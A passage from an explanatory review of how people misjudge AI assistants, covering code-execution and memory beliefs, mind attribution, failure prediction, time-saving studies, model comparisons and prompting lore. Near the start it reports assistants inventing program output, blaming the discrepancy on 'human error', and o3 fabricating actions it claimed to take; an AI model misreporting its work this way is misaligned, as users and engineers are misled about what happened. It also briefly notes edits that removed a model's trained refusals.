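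It is unclear from the conversation what this user believed. Someone who thought the program had run would have good reason to trust the result, because a correct program of this kind can only return numbers from the list. They might add up each group, find that it came to 389, and move on. If they noticed the stray 6, they would probably look for a bug in the program. If they then reported that the assistant writes faulty programs, engineers would investigate the wrong problem, because the program may have been fine and the assistant invented the output.

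In another conversation, a user caught a similar error by running the assistant's program. The user had asked how many adjustable values a neural network had. The assistant answered 7,155,072 and supplied a program to count them, which gave 6,565,536. When the user asked about the difference, the assistant blamed manual calculation, which it called "prone to human error".

### Beliefs that have since become true

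Some of these misconceptions would be correct about other products. In 2023, while WildChat was still collecting conversations, OpenAI released a tool for running Python with GPT-4, first as an option for paying subscribers and later as a standard feature. A person who asked GPT-4 to run a program could therefore be right or wrong about its abilities depending on which chat window they used. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* that the abilities of ChatGPT and Gemini have expanded so quickly that each has become an "ecosystem".

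Having a tool does not guarantee that the assistant used it for a particular answer. O'Brien and colleagues quote a technical report finding that o3, a later OpenAI model, often made up actions it claimed to have taken and defended them when users objected. The refusal rates they report come from older models and may not hold for current ones. Users of a product that can run code still need evidence from outside the conversation, such as a record of the run, to know whether it ran a given program.

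Memory is more complicated. WildChat users who expected the assistant to recall an earlier conversation were wrong, but the same expectation can be right for a product that stores information about its users. Lin distinguishes three places where information can be:

- The model itself holds a compressed and incomplete version of its training data, which does not change during use.
- The context, which is the text the model receives for its next reply, holds the current conversation, up to a limit.
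- Storage outside the model holds saved notes, profiles and documents, and the harness copies some of them into the context.

If a user tells a chatbot about an allergy on Monday and it mentions the allergy on Thursday, the harness may have copied in a saved note, leaving the model itself unchanged. The user may instead conclude that the model has learned about them. If the chatbot later recommends a dish containing the allergen, the harness may have failed to copy the note, or the model may have ignored it. A user who pictures a single memory cannot tell these faults apart, and might also delete a conversation without realising that the product still has the note.

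New features can also make cautious beliefs outdated. Lin quotes an Association for Psychological Science policy warning that some language models learned only from material published before a certain date and therefore "present an incomplete picture". This applies to a model working without search, but a product that can search can find newer material, so whether its answer is up to date depends on what it finds and how well it uses those results.

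Lin's fifth misconception, that safety training is a removable filter, can likewise mislead someone trying to explain a refusal. The official app for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 has filters that interrupt answers on politically sensitive subjects, but the model also learned to refuse some of these questions in training, so removing the filters would leave some refusals in place. Independent groups have reduced these remaining refusals by training or editing the model further.

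### Attributing a mind to the model

The sixth misconception is about how much of a mind people see in a chatbot. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested whether a video less than five minutes long could change this. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or none. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and described what they were good for, and the third presented them as potential companions.

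Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired. Those who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, against 2.40 for everyone else. The difference remained when the researchers excluded the five capacities that the video had mentioned. Those who saw the video gave higher ratings for both thinking (5.00 against 4.47) and emotions (2.15 against 1.62), while ratings for bodily capacities hardly differed. Even people who hadn't seen it rated the models fairly high on thinking and very low on emotions.

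Viewers of the companion video saw more of a mind in the model than viewers of the tool video did, but they trusted its output less, rating their trust at 4.31 out of 7 compared with 4.77.

In August 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities, and the companion video had a similar effect. This time participants also answered eight two-choice factual questions with help from a fictitious AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's responses were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that people could dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, followed by the claim that the authorities had banned diving there. Chen and colleagues measured reliance by how often participants chose Theta's answer.

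Overall, the videos made no significant difference to reliance. Participants agreed with Theta about 75 per cent of the time, and the four groups' averages were within about two percentage points of one another. Participants agreed with 85 per cent of Theta's consistent responses and 62 per cent of its contradictory ones. Viewers of the machine video agreed with 57 per cent of the contradictory ones, and this larger drop was statistically significant. Explaining how a model generates text may therefore make people somewhat more alert to contradictions, at least for a few minutes in a low-stakes quiz.

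Consistent false answers are harder to catch. The researchers chose questions that few people could answer from their own knowledge, and participants were no less likely to agree with Theta when it was wrong. The study did not test whether the machine video helped with such errors.

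## How well people predict where a model will fail

A user who knows which tasks a model tends to fail at can do those tasks themselves or check the results more carefully. Without that knowledge, they must check everything or accept some errors. Researchers have tested this knowledge by asking people to predict how a model will perform. In other experiments, researchers have asked people how much time AI saves them, which ought to be easier to judge because they experience it directly.

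### Generalising from one answer to another

Nobody can try a model on every question, so people generalise from the answers they have seen. Someone who sees a chatbot solve a college physics problem may expect it to manage school arithmetic, but not change their view of its knowledge of Japanese literature. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this the human generalization function, written b(x | x′, f). It is a person's belief, from 0 to 1, that model f will answer a new question x correctly, given that they have seen its answer to question x′. If seeing the answer to x′ raises someone's estimate for x from 60 to 75 per cent, b is 0.75.

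The researchers measured these beliefs in an online survey. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered another question, and then gave a new estimate for the first. Each participant did this for 15 pairs of questions, without being told the model's name. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, covering subjects such as law and mathematics.

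In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs, most answers did not change people's estimates. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and showed participants mostly those pairs. They collected 18,972 examples.

People generalised in fairly regular ways. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, BERT identified which was which about 81 per cent of the time. It also predicted that people would revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer (46 per cent of the time) than after a right one (32 per cent). For example, a mistake on a basic question about colours would make people doubt the model on advanced chemistry, but a correct answer would barely change their expectations.

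Expecting someone who answers one question correctly to answer a related one correctly is sensible with a person, but it can fail with a language model. Meta's Llama-2 70B correctly calculated an economic quantity but failed a basic arithmetic question. It tracked the players' positions in one soccer puzzle but not in another with nearly the same wording. In both cases, survey participants who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

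### How a better model can have a higher error rate

Benchmarks give every model the same questions, so a model that is at least as good as another on every question can't score lower. In ordinary use, people choose the questions, and they may choose harder ones for a model that impresses them. Vafa and colleagues prove that this can reverse the ranking. If one model correctly answers everything that another does, and neither is always right or always wrong, questions can be chosen for each so that the weaker model is more accurate on the ones it receives. The proof does not show how often people choose questions this way.

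Suppose a team has 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. The small model S solves 90 per cent of the easy tasks and 20 per cent of the hard ones, while the large model L solves 92 and 80 per cent. The team soon learns that S usually fails at hard tasks and gives it only the easy ones, but gives L all 200 tasks.

| | Model S | Model L |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks delegated | 100 easy | 100 easy and 100 hard |
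| Solved | 90 | 92 + 80 = 172 |
| Failed | 10 | 8 + 20 = 28 |
| Error rate on delegated work | 10% | 14% |

L is better at both kinds of task, yet it has a higher error rate because the team gives it harder work. If it received only the easy tasks, its error rate would be 8 per cent.

The error rate doesn't measure how much work gets done. L completes 172 tasks correctly and S only 90, so a team using S has to do the 100 hard tasks itself or leave them undone. If people do them and get more than 18 wrong, the team makes more errors overall with S. If the hard tasks stay undone, L gives the team 82 more correct results and 18 more errors, so L is the better choice unless an error does more than about 4.6 times as much harm as a correct result does good.

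A team may also see a higher error rate without having misjudged L. They may know that it fails on one in five hard tasks and delegate those tasks anyway because the results are easy to check. The danger arises if they expect L to be as reliable on hard tasks as on easy ones and check both equally lightly. They then have nearly three times as many errors to catch, most of them in the hard tasks.

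Vafa and colleagues tested whether real models had this problem by comparing eight models' answers with BERT's estimates of what people would expect from them. They scored the match from 0 to 1 for users who needed different levels of confidence before delegating a question. GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) for users who would delegate if they thought the model more likely than not to be right. For users who wanted to be 99 per cent sure, GPT-4 scored lowest (0.379) and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest (0.392). The researchers concluded that larger models can give people false confidence when the consequences of a mistake are serious.

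The evidence for that conclusion is weak. GPT-4 still had the highest score at a 90 per cent threshold, and the gap between the best and worst models at 99 per cent was only 0.013. At that threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong. The formula adjusts for the number of such questions, so making fewer mistakes barely raises GPT-4's score. The models are also old, and the researchers expected people's generalisations to change as they learned more about what models can do. Participants also made each estimate after seeing a single answer, whereas a regular user may have seen thousands.

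### Expecting an AI to be equally good at everything

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* that more experience only partly corrected people's expectations. They asked 203 American crowd workers to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI system. Two-thirds of them then saw the true scores. The researchers had chosen AI systems about as accurate on each topic as the human partners, so the scores gave participants no reason to judge the two kinds of partner differently.

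Participants who received no feedback expected an AI partner to get 3.0 more questions right than they did in each set, compared with 0.8 more for a human partner. Those who saw the true scores adjusted quickly over the first four to six sets, then slowly. Even at the end, they rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate people.

Participants also expected an AI's abilities to be much more closely correlated than a person's. After a first round with a weak AI partner, they lowered their estimates on all four topics, even though they had already been underestimating it on mathematics and video games. By the final round they had noticed some differences between topics, but underestimated them. Someone who makes this mistake with a coding agent will check its work too little where it is weak and too much where it is strong.

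The experiment gave participants only four sets of questions on each topic, and it used trivia and older language models. Developers who use the same agent every day have far more experience with it, but they rarely receive an accurate score after each task, and they never learn about the errors they miss.

### Which errors people learn to spot

People also need to recognise what a model's errors have in common. *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur et al., 2026) tested this with 45 people and a system that translated recorded French into English text. Participants could listen to each French sentence and read its translation. Another AI system then used the translated passage to answer a comprehension question, and participants had to make sure it answered correctly.

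To do this, they could send any sentence to a "professional" for retranslation. A correct answer earned up to 12 points, with a share deducted for each sentence they sent, and they lost six points if they missed an error that led to a wrong answer. The best strategy was therefore to find the faulty sentence and send only that one. Eleven of the 16 passages contained an error that mattered, and the other five needed no correction.

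Participants with intermediate or fluent French improved with practice. Those with only basic French did not, and tended to send more sentences to avoid the penalty. Someone who asks a coding agent for a program in a language they can't read is in a similar position. They can see when the program crashes, but are unlikely to spot a plausible mistake in the code.

Participants most easily learned to spot translations that sounded unnatural or incomplete, and errors caused by noise or similar-sounding words. They had the most trouble using the topic as a clue. The system translated passages about science better than passages about sport, but the screen didn't label the topic, and the researchers suspect that participants did not recognise it. A consistent weakness on a category of tasks can therefore be hard to learn, because no single sentence looks odd.

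Some participants received either a French transcript or highlighting on likely errors. With highlighting, the system answered 70 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 65 per cent without help, but participants sent off so many highlighted sentences that their average score fell from 46.9 points to 38.5. Those with the transcript averaged 49.8 points and got 68 per cent of questions correct. Each group had only 15 people, but the results suggest that marking possible errors can help people catch them without teaching them when to expect one.

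### Misjudging how much time AI saves

People can measure time more easily than they can spot a wrong answer, but they still misjudge how much time AI saves, as Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *The efficiency-gain illusion*. Their three pre-registered studies included 2,691 participants and used GPT-4o and 24 simple tasks, such as adding two numbers or writing a thank-you message.

In one study, 600 people predicted how long tasks would take them alone and with help. Some made predictions about help from AI, and others about help from another participant. A partly overlapping group of 1,001 people did the tasks, randomly assigned to work alone or with AI. Those who made predictions about AI expected it to save 55.7 seconds per task on average, but it saved only 7.5 seconds, which was not statistically significant. People were roughly right about how long the tasks would take by hand,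 but they expected a task to take 43 seconds with AI, when it took 86. They may have overlooked the time needed to use the chatbot, since writing the prompt alone took 49 seconds on average. On the easiest tasks, people who used AI were 10 seconds slower than those who did not.

Using AI made this misjudgment worse. In another of the studies, participants were assigned to do two tasks with or without AI, and then chose whether to use it on two easy ones. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5 per cent of the time, compared with 27.7 per cent for the others. Those who had started with AI were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster. The study measured choices only a few minutes later, on tasks so short that the chatbot had little opportunity to help.

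Professional developers made a similar mistake on longer tasks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

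Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut task time by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39 per cent reduction and machine learning specialists 38 per cent.

The developers had recorded how long each task took, but they could not know how long the same task would have taken by the other method, so they had to guess. A developer who says that AI saved an hour on a fix is making the same kind of guess.

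### METR's results with newer tools

The slowdown finding does not apply to current tools. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones took part, and METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
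| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals are consistent with no change, but METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger than estimated. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30 to 50 per cent said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people.

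Developers may be better at predicting which tasks suit AI than at predicting how much time it will save. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected to be much shorter with AI. Developers' forecasts may therefore help them decide what to delegate, even if they exaggerate the benefit.

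Self-reported gains have become very large. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers to three versions of the question were between 1.4 and 2 times. The two measures can differ because AI makes it easy to do things that were not worth doing before. For example, a researcher might use AI to quickly build an interactive display of their data that would have taken days by hand but adds little to the project.

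METR gave several reasons to doubt the estimates. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part.

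Records of people's work can replace only some of the guessing. METR (2026) tried to estimate time savings from 5,305 Claude Code transcripts produced by seven of its technical staff. A language model guessed how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this guess with the time people had spent, which came from records. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times.

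METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a more recent pilot, avoided asking anyone to work without AI. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This is good evidence of progress between the two models, at least on this task, but the pilot did not measure how much time either one saves compared with working without AI.

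It is therefore unclear how far developers misjudge today's tools. When METR published its survey in May 2026, it knew of only one study that had compared estimates with measurements for the same developers, its own early 2025 trial with 16 people.

### Why an improved model can make a team worse

Even an accurate mental model can become outdated when a company updates the product. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. As Han and colleagues describe the task, participants decided whether an object was defective and could accept or override an AI system's recommendation. They earned money for correct decisions and paid steep penalties for errors, which gave them a reason to learn when to overrule the system.

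Suppose a coding agent fails on 20 of every 100 tasks, and all 20 involve changes to a database. A developer who has learned this checks every database change and corrects the errors, so none reach the finished program. After an update, the agent fails on only 10 of every 100 tasks, but these now involve dates and time zones. The developer keeps checking the database changes, finds nothing wrong, and approves the other tasks unread. The agent makes half as many errors, but the number that reach the finished program has risen from zero to 10.

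If the 10 remaining failures had been among the old database errors, the developer would still have caught them all. Bansal and colleagues call an update more compatible the more the new model still gets right of what the old one got right. They proposed penalising new errors during training, which can make updates more compatible but somewhat less accurate overall. A company that knows which kinds of task its model now handles less reliably could also tell its users.

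The harm lasts until the developer learns the new pattern of errors. Kelly and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people find an AI's errors harder to predict when the pattern is complex or partly random. Frequent updates can also leave too little time to learn each pattern. A change to the harness can change where errors occur, just as a new model can.

In the meantime, the developer may well complain that the agent has got worse. More errors do now reach the finished program, even though a company that tested only the agent would find that it had improved.

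## How accurate developers' beliefs about model differences are

Many developers who use coding agents choose a model according to what they think it is good at. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 of these agents' users, all developers. Seventy-three per cent matched the model to the difficulty of the task, 59 per cent matched it to specific capabilities, and 41 per cent used different models at different stages, such as planning and writing code. Only 27 per cent usually kept the tool's default model.

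The researchers recruited people in August and September 2026 through social media and referrals, and then through Prolific, a website for paid studies. They received 583 submissions and rejected 380, most of them because they were completed implausibly fast. Nearly two-thirds of the remaining developers lived in the United States, half used agents every day, and 91 per cent used at least two agents. People who use several agents have more opportunity to compare them, so developers in general may choose less deliberately than these respondents. The answers are self-reports, and a choice of model does not always reflect a belief about quality. Only 9 per cent said that cost and usage limits did not affect their use, so some may send easy tasks to a weaker model just because it is cheaper.

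A developer who says "Claude is better than GPT at debugging" is making several claims at once:

- The two models differ at debugging.
- The developer can tell their work apart, and is not just reacting to the name.
- The developer knows which of them does it better.
- The difference comes from the model, and not from the harness or the settings.

### Whether models differ

Models differ, and the differences often depend on the task. *TREAT* (2025) compared models on several kinds of coding work and found that no model led on all of them. OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest on reasoning about code, and Claude Sonnet 4 on finding vulnerabilities. GPT-5 scored 98.4 per cent on summarising code but 26.9 per cent on reviewing it.

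Newer models are harder to tell apart by whether their code works. In *PerfArena* (2026), 12 of 13 models solved more than 90 per cent of a set of programming problems, counting each problem once per language. Their correct programs still differed in speed. The slowest model's programs took 1.6 times as long to run as GPT-6 Astra's, and 3.6 times as long on a set of heavier programs. On the first set, a model usually solved a problem in every language or in none, but which model wrote the fastest code depended on the language. *PerfCodeBench* (2026) found a similar pattern among six older models. GPT-5.4 did best on a measure of efficiency in C and C++, and Claude Opus 4.5 did best in Go and Java.

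A belief like "use Claude for Go" can therefore be right about how fast the code runs but wrong about how often it works. A developer who never times the programs would not notice the difference in speed.

### Whether people can tell models apart

Software can recognise a model's writing quite reliably. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five chat models. It identified the source of new answers 97.1 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. Shuffling the words in a similar test barely reduced accuracy, which means that much of the signal lay in word choice. Accuracy was lower for closely related models. For four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, it was 59.8 per cent, against 25 per cent for guessing.

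Without special training, some language models can tell which company's model wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by 34 models and asked five models, some of them among the 34, to name the writer. The three best judges named the right company for at least 97 per cent of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but rarely the right version. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate judge, identified the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, and the judges typically named an older model from the same company. They also attributed nearly all texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude, possibly because Moonshot had trained its model on Claude's output.

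A developer who suspects that a company has swapped one version of its model for another has to notice a much smaller difference than the one between two companies' models. Comparing the developer to the judges is somewhat unfair, because the judges knew little about recent models and the developer may have used both versions for weeks. But Desai and colleagues tested prose, and a Python function leaves less room for style than an opinion piece.

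There seems to be no published test of whether developers can tell coding models apart without labels. The nearest evidence is *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), which found that 1,054 people shown news texts could not reliably tell which ones a language model had written. That is a different distinction, and someone who can't make it might still recognise the habits of an agent they use every day.

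### Guessing the maker of an anonymous model

Companies sometimes test a new model by releasing it anonymously on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. In March 2026 developers could try one called Hunter Alpha, which the Chinese company Xiaomi later said was an early version of its MiMo-V2-Pro, according to *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The article appeared while developers were still trying to identify a newer anonymous model, Ox Alpha, so readers can check their guess against the answer.

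Ox Alpha, an unidentified model, arrived on 20 August 2026. 凤凰网 reported that the most popular guess linked it to the GLM-5 series from the Chinese company Z.ai. A week later, BigGo Finance's *Mystery 'Ox Alpha' Model That Took Silicon Valley by Storm* (2026) identified it as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash. The guess was right, but the developers had not relied on style alone. They had also examined error messages and the model's tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model reads, and this evidence identifies a model more directly than style does.

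Users' guesses based on style were less consistent for Union Alpha, which appeared on OpenRouter in September. One user thought it talked very much like GPT, while others took it for another GLM model, according to 华尔街见闻's *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭！上线首日跑掉20亿Token，部分网友实测称性能直逼 Astra*.

### Which model developers prefer when they cannot see the name

Blind comparisons test more directly which model is better. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension for the code editor VS Code that showed developers two completions for the code they were writing, each from a different model. Developers could accept one with a keystroke, which counted as a vote, or ignore both. The extension randomized their order and waited until both were ready, so that a faster model gained no advantage. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

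The resulting ranking bore little resemblance to those of standard benchmarks. Its rank correlations with three coding benchmarks were between −0.15 and 0.10, where 1 means that two rankings agree completely and 0 means that they are unrelated. Its correlation with the coding votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, was 0.62. These figures are rough because each is based on at most ten models, but they suggest that a developer who chose from a benchmark table would have learned little about which suggestions other developers accept.

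For these models, the votes support developers' beliefs about differences between kinds of work more than their beliefs about differences between programming languages. Chi and colleagues found that one model's win rate against another changed substantially between algorithm design and the code behind websites and apps in 28 of 90 possible cases, but between Python and other languages in only six. Five models in the middle of the table had similar scores, so the 11,604 votes were not enough to justify a firm belief about how those five rank.

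A vote reflects what looked right to the developer at the time. Half of the votes came within seven seconds of the suggestions appearing, which is enough time to see whether a suggestion fits but often not enough to find a bug in it.

Windsurf, a code editor made by Cognition, has a similar feature for coding agents, called Arena Mode. Cognition's *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard* reports results from 40,000 votes collected in a week. Users could vote for the first model to finish without waiting for the second, which had a large effect on the results. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fast model, beat GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 on its low setting beat the same model on its medium setting. Speed is a good reason to prefer a model, but users who voted before the slower model finished could not compare the quality of the code.

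Cognition also ranked its own fast model, SWE-1.5, so it stood to benefit from a voting rule that rewards speed. SWE-1.5 beat Claude Haiku. The company published confidence intervals but no breakdown by task or user. No model won more than 80 per cent of its comparisons, so someone who correctly picked the best model overall would still often have seen it lose.

### Better for whom

Developers can also disagree because they want different things from the code. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, Szych and Schwerk (2026) had three models each write a program that builds an evolutionary tree from DNA sequences, and ten developers reviewed the results. Six said they would rather work with Claude Opus 4's program and four chose DeepSeek-V3's, though Claude's had passed two of seven tests and DeepSeek's had passed five. Ten reviewers and one program per model are too few to rank the models, but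 the reviewers found Claude's program easier to modify and test, which a correctness score doesn't measure.

This may be why benchmarks often seem wrong to the people who read them. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all AI specialists or other technical workers, and 86 per cent had encountered a model that felt significantly different from its benchmark scores. The researchers then rewrote programming problems to suit four imaginary users and had language models judge the answers from each user's point of view. In one pairing, judged from the imaginary beginner's point of view, a model won 3 per cent of comparisons with the original wording and 77 per cent with wording suited to a beginner. Rewriting the problems without tailoring them to anyone made little difference.

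No real beginners took part, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the result shows how two developers could disagree about the same two models and both be right about their own work.

### What the name adds

Researchers can measure how much of a preference comes from a model's name by changing the name and keeping the output the same. They have mostly done this with AI judges. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written the text. False labels shifted preferences by up to 50 percentage points. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that judges scored work higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another's, even when the labels named no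 model.

Names had little effect on other judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI judges favoured answers by their own model in a medical evaluation, and most of this bias remained when the researchers hid the names. The judges were probably responding to familiar style or formatting. Hiding names therefore does not guarantee an impartial comparison.

Experiments that labelled text as written by a human or an AI have had mixed results. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) found that the labels biased people's ratings of literary style. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people preferred AI-written relationship advice even when it was labelled as human-written.

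No experiment appears to have tested developers' opinions of models by swapping the models' names. Cognition's chief technology officer complains of "so much confirmation bias" in opinions about which models are best. The claim is plausible, but it is one person's impression, from a post promoting a feature that hides model names.

### Model, harness or settings

A developer can notice a real difference and still be wrong about its cause. In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) ran three models in six harnesses on the same 100 programming tasks. The table shows how many tasks each combination solved.

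| Model | OpenHands | OpenCode | SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent | Agentless | AutoCodeRover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 63 | 61 | 22 | 57 | 39 | 19 |
| Devstral-Small | 54 | 44 | 31 | 22 | 17 | 27 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 42 | 51 | 51 | 49 | 23 | 28 |

A developer who tried the models in OpenHands would conclude that Qwen was the best and GLM the worst, while a colleague who used SWE-agent would conclude the opposite. Both would be wrong to present their experience as a fact about the models, even though they described it correctly. The most common type of failure also changed with the harness, so a belief such as "this model gives up too early" may not hold in another product.

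Each combination attempted each task only once, so small gaps in the table mean little. The three models are also small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and the strongest models may depend less on their harness. But developers who compare Claude in Claude Code with GPT in Codex change the model and the harness together, so they cannot tell from experience alone which one made the difference.

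Changes to a model's settings are even harder to detect from outside. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested a statistical method for catching services that secretly substitute a cheaper model. The method raised a flag 78 per cent of the time when the model was different, and 8 per cent of the time when only the temperature, which controls how random the output is, had changed slightly. Its designers wanted it to ignore such small changes. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) used accuracy tests on companies that resell access to models. The tests could show that a reseller's answers differed from the advertised model's, but could not rule out that the reseller had changed the instructions or how much effort the model put into reasoning. A developer who compares a few answers by eye has far less evidence than either method uses.

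### Threats, tips and politeness

Developers also have theories about how to handle a model, and some users offer it money or threaten it. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) found that promising a tip of $1, $10 or $100 significantly improved the accuracy of a small model, Llama-7B. Tips made very little difference to ChatGPT, and promising $1,000 worked less well than promising smaller sums on every model tested. Someone who read about the Llama-7B result could easily have carried the habit over to models on which it made little difference.

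Rudeness gained a similar reputation. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) asked GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions, each in five tones. It answered 80.8 per cent correctly when asked very politely and 84.8 per cent when asked very rudely. The difference was statistically significant, but it amounts to two questions out of 50. The researchers ran the same questions ten times, which cannot show whether the result would hold for other questions.

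The same two researchers later repeated the test with 570 questions, four models and new wording (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*). GPT-4o did slightly worse with the very rude wording than with the very polite wording. The table shows the difference in accuracy between four of the tones and a neutral request, in percentage points.

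| Tone | GPT-4o | GPT-5 nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | +0.8 | −0.1 | −0.9 | −1.4 |
| Very polite | +0.6 | −0.1 | −1.6 | −1.8 |
| Rude | +1.2 | +0.4 | −2.5 | −3.0 |
| Threatening | +0.9 | +0.5 | −1.6 | −1.2 |

Threatening that the model's "environment will be wiped and permanently terminated" slightly helped the two OpenAI models and slightly hurt the two Gemini ones. No tone was best for all four. The researchers used only one wording for each tone, so some of the differences may not be due to tone. For example, the rude request also included an instruction not to "give any extra text", which could shorten the model's reasoning.

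Tone affected the length of the answers much more than their accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used 1,222 tokens per answer on average after the neutral request and 2,195 after a polite one. A user might notice the longer answers and assume that politeness had improved them. However, *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found no significant difference in how people rated the quality of ChatGPT's answers to polite and impolite requests.

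### Instruction files for coding agents

Many developers write an instruction file for their coding agent, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that describes the project and how to work on it. Companies that make agents recommend this. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen (2026) tested such files with several agents and models. The agents followed the instructions, but the files did not generally help them complete more tasks and raised the cost by over 20 per cent on average. Project overviews did not help, though the files were useful for specifying unusual coding practices.

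*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reached a similar result in 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks. The experiment ruled out an effect of more than about 10 to 15 percentage points on the agents' success rate, but a smaller benefit is still possible. The agents failed mostly because they designed or connected the code badly, which a description of the project could not fix.

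When a developer writes "always use our own date library" in an agent's instruction file and sees the agent use that library, the developer has good evidence that the agent reads the file, but not that the file makes the agent better at fixing bugs.

### How lore survives an average effect of zero

Large effects can cancel out in an average. Suppose politeness raises a model's chance of success from 40 to 80 per cent on ten of 100 questions, lowers it from 80 to 40 per cent on another ten, and makes no difference on the other 80. Its average effect is zero, but a developer who works on one of the first ten will correctly find that politeness doubles the success rate on that question.

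*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that politeness sometimes helped a model and sometimes hurt it, and that it was hard to predict which would happen on a given question. Beliefs about prompting can therefore be based on accurate observations and still be a poor guide to the next task.

Developers can also keep believing that a wording helps when it has no effect on any question. People tend to try a trick after something has gone wrong. If an agent succeeds at a task three times in four whatever the wording, a retry after a failure will also succeed three times in four, so a threat added to the retry will usually seem to have worked. To have a good chance of detecting a real improvement in success rate from 60 to 80 per cent on a single task, a developer would need about 80 attempts with each wording.

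The order in which a developer tries two equally good models can make one seem better. Suppose each model solves 75 per cent of tasks and fails at random. The developer always starts with model A and switches to model B when A fails. Over 100 tasks, A fails about 25 times, and B then solves about 19 of those tasks. The developer never sees A succeed where B failed, because B never goes first, and may well conclude that B is the better model for difficult problems. Alternating which model goes first would correct this impression.

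### The study that is missing

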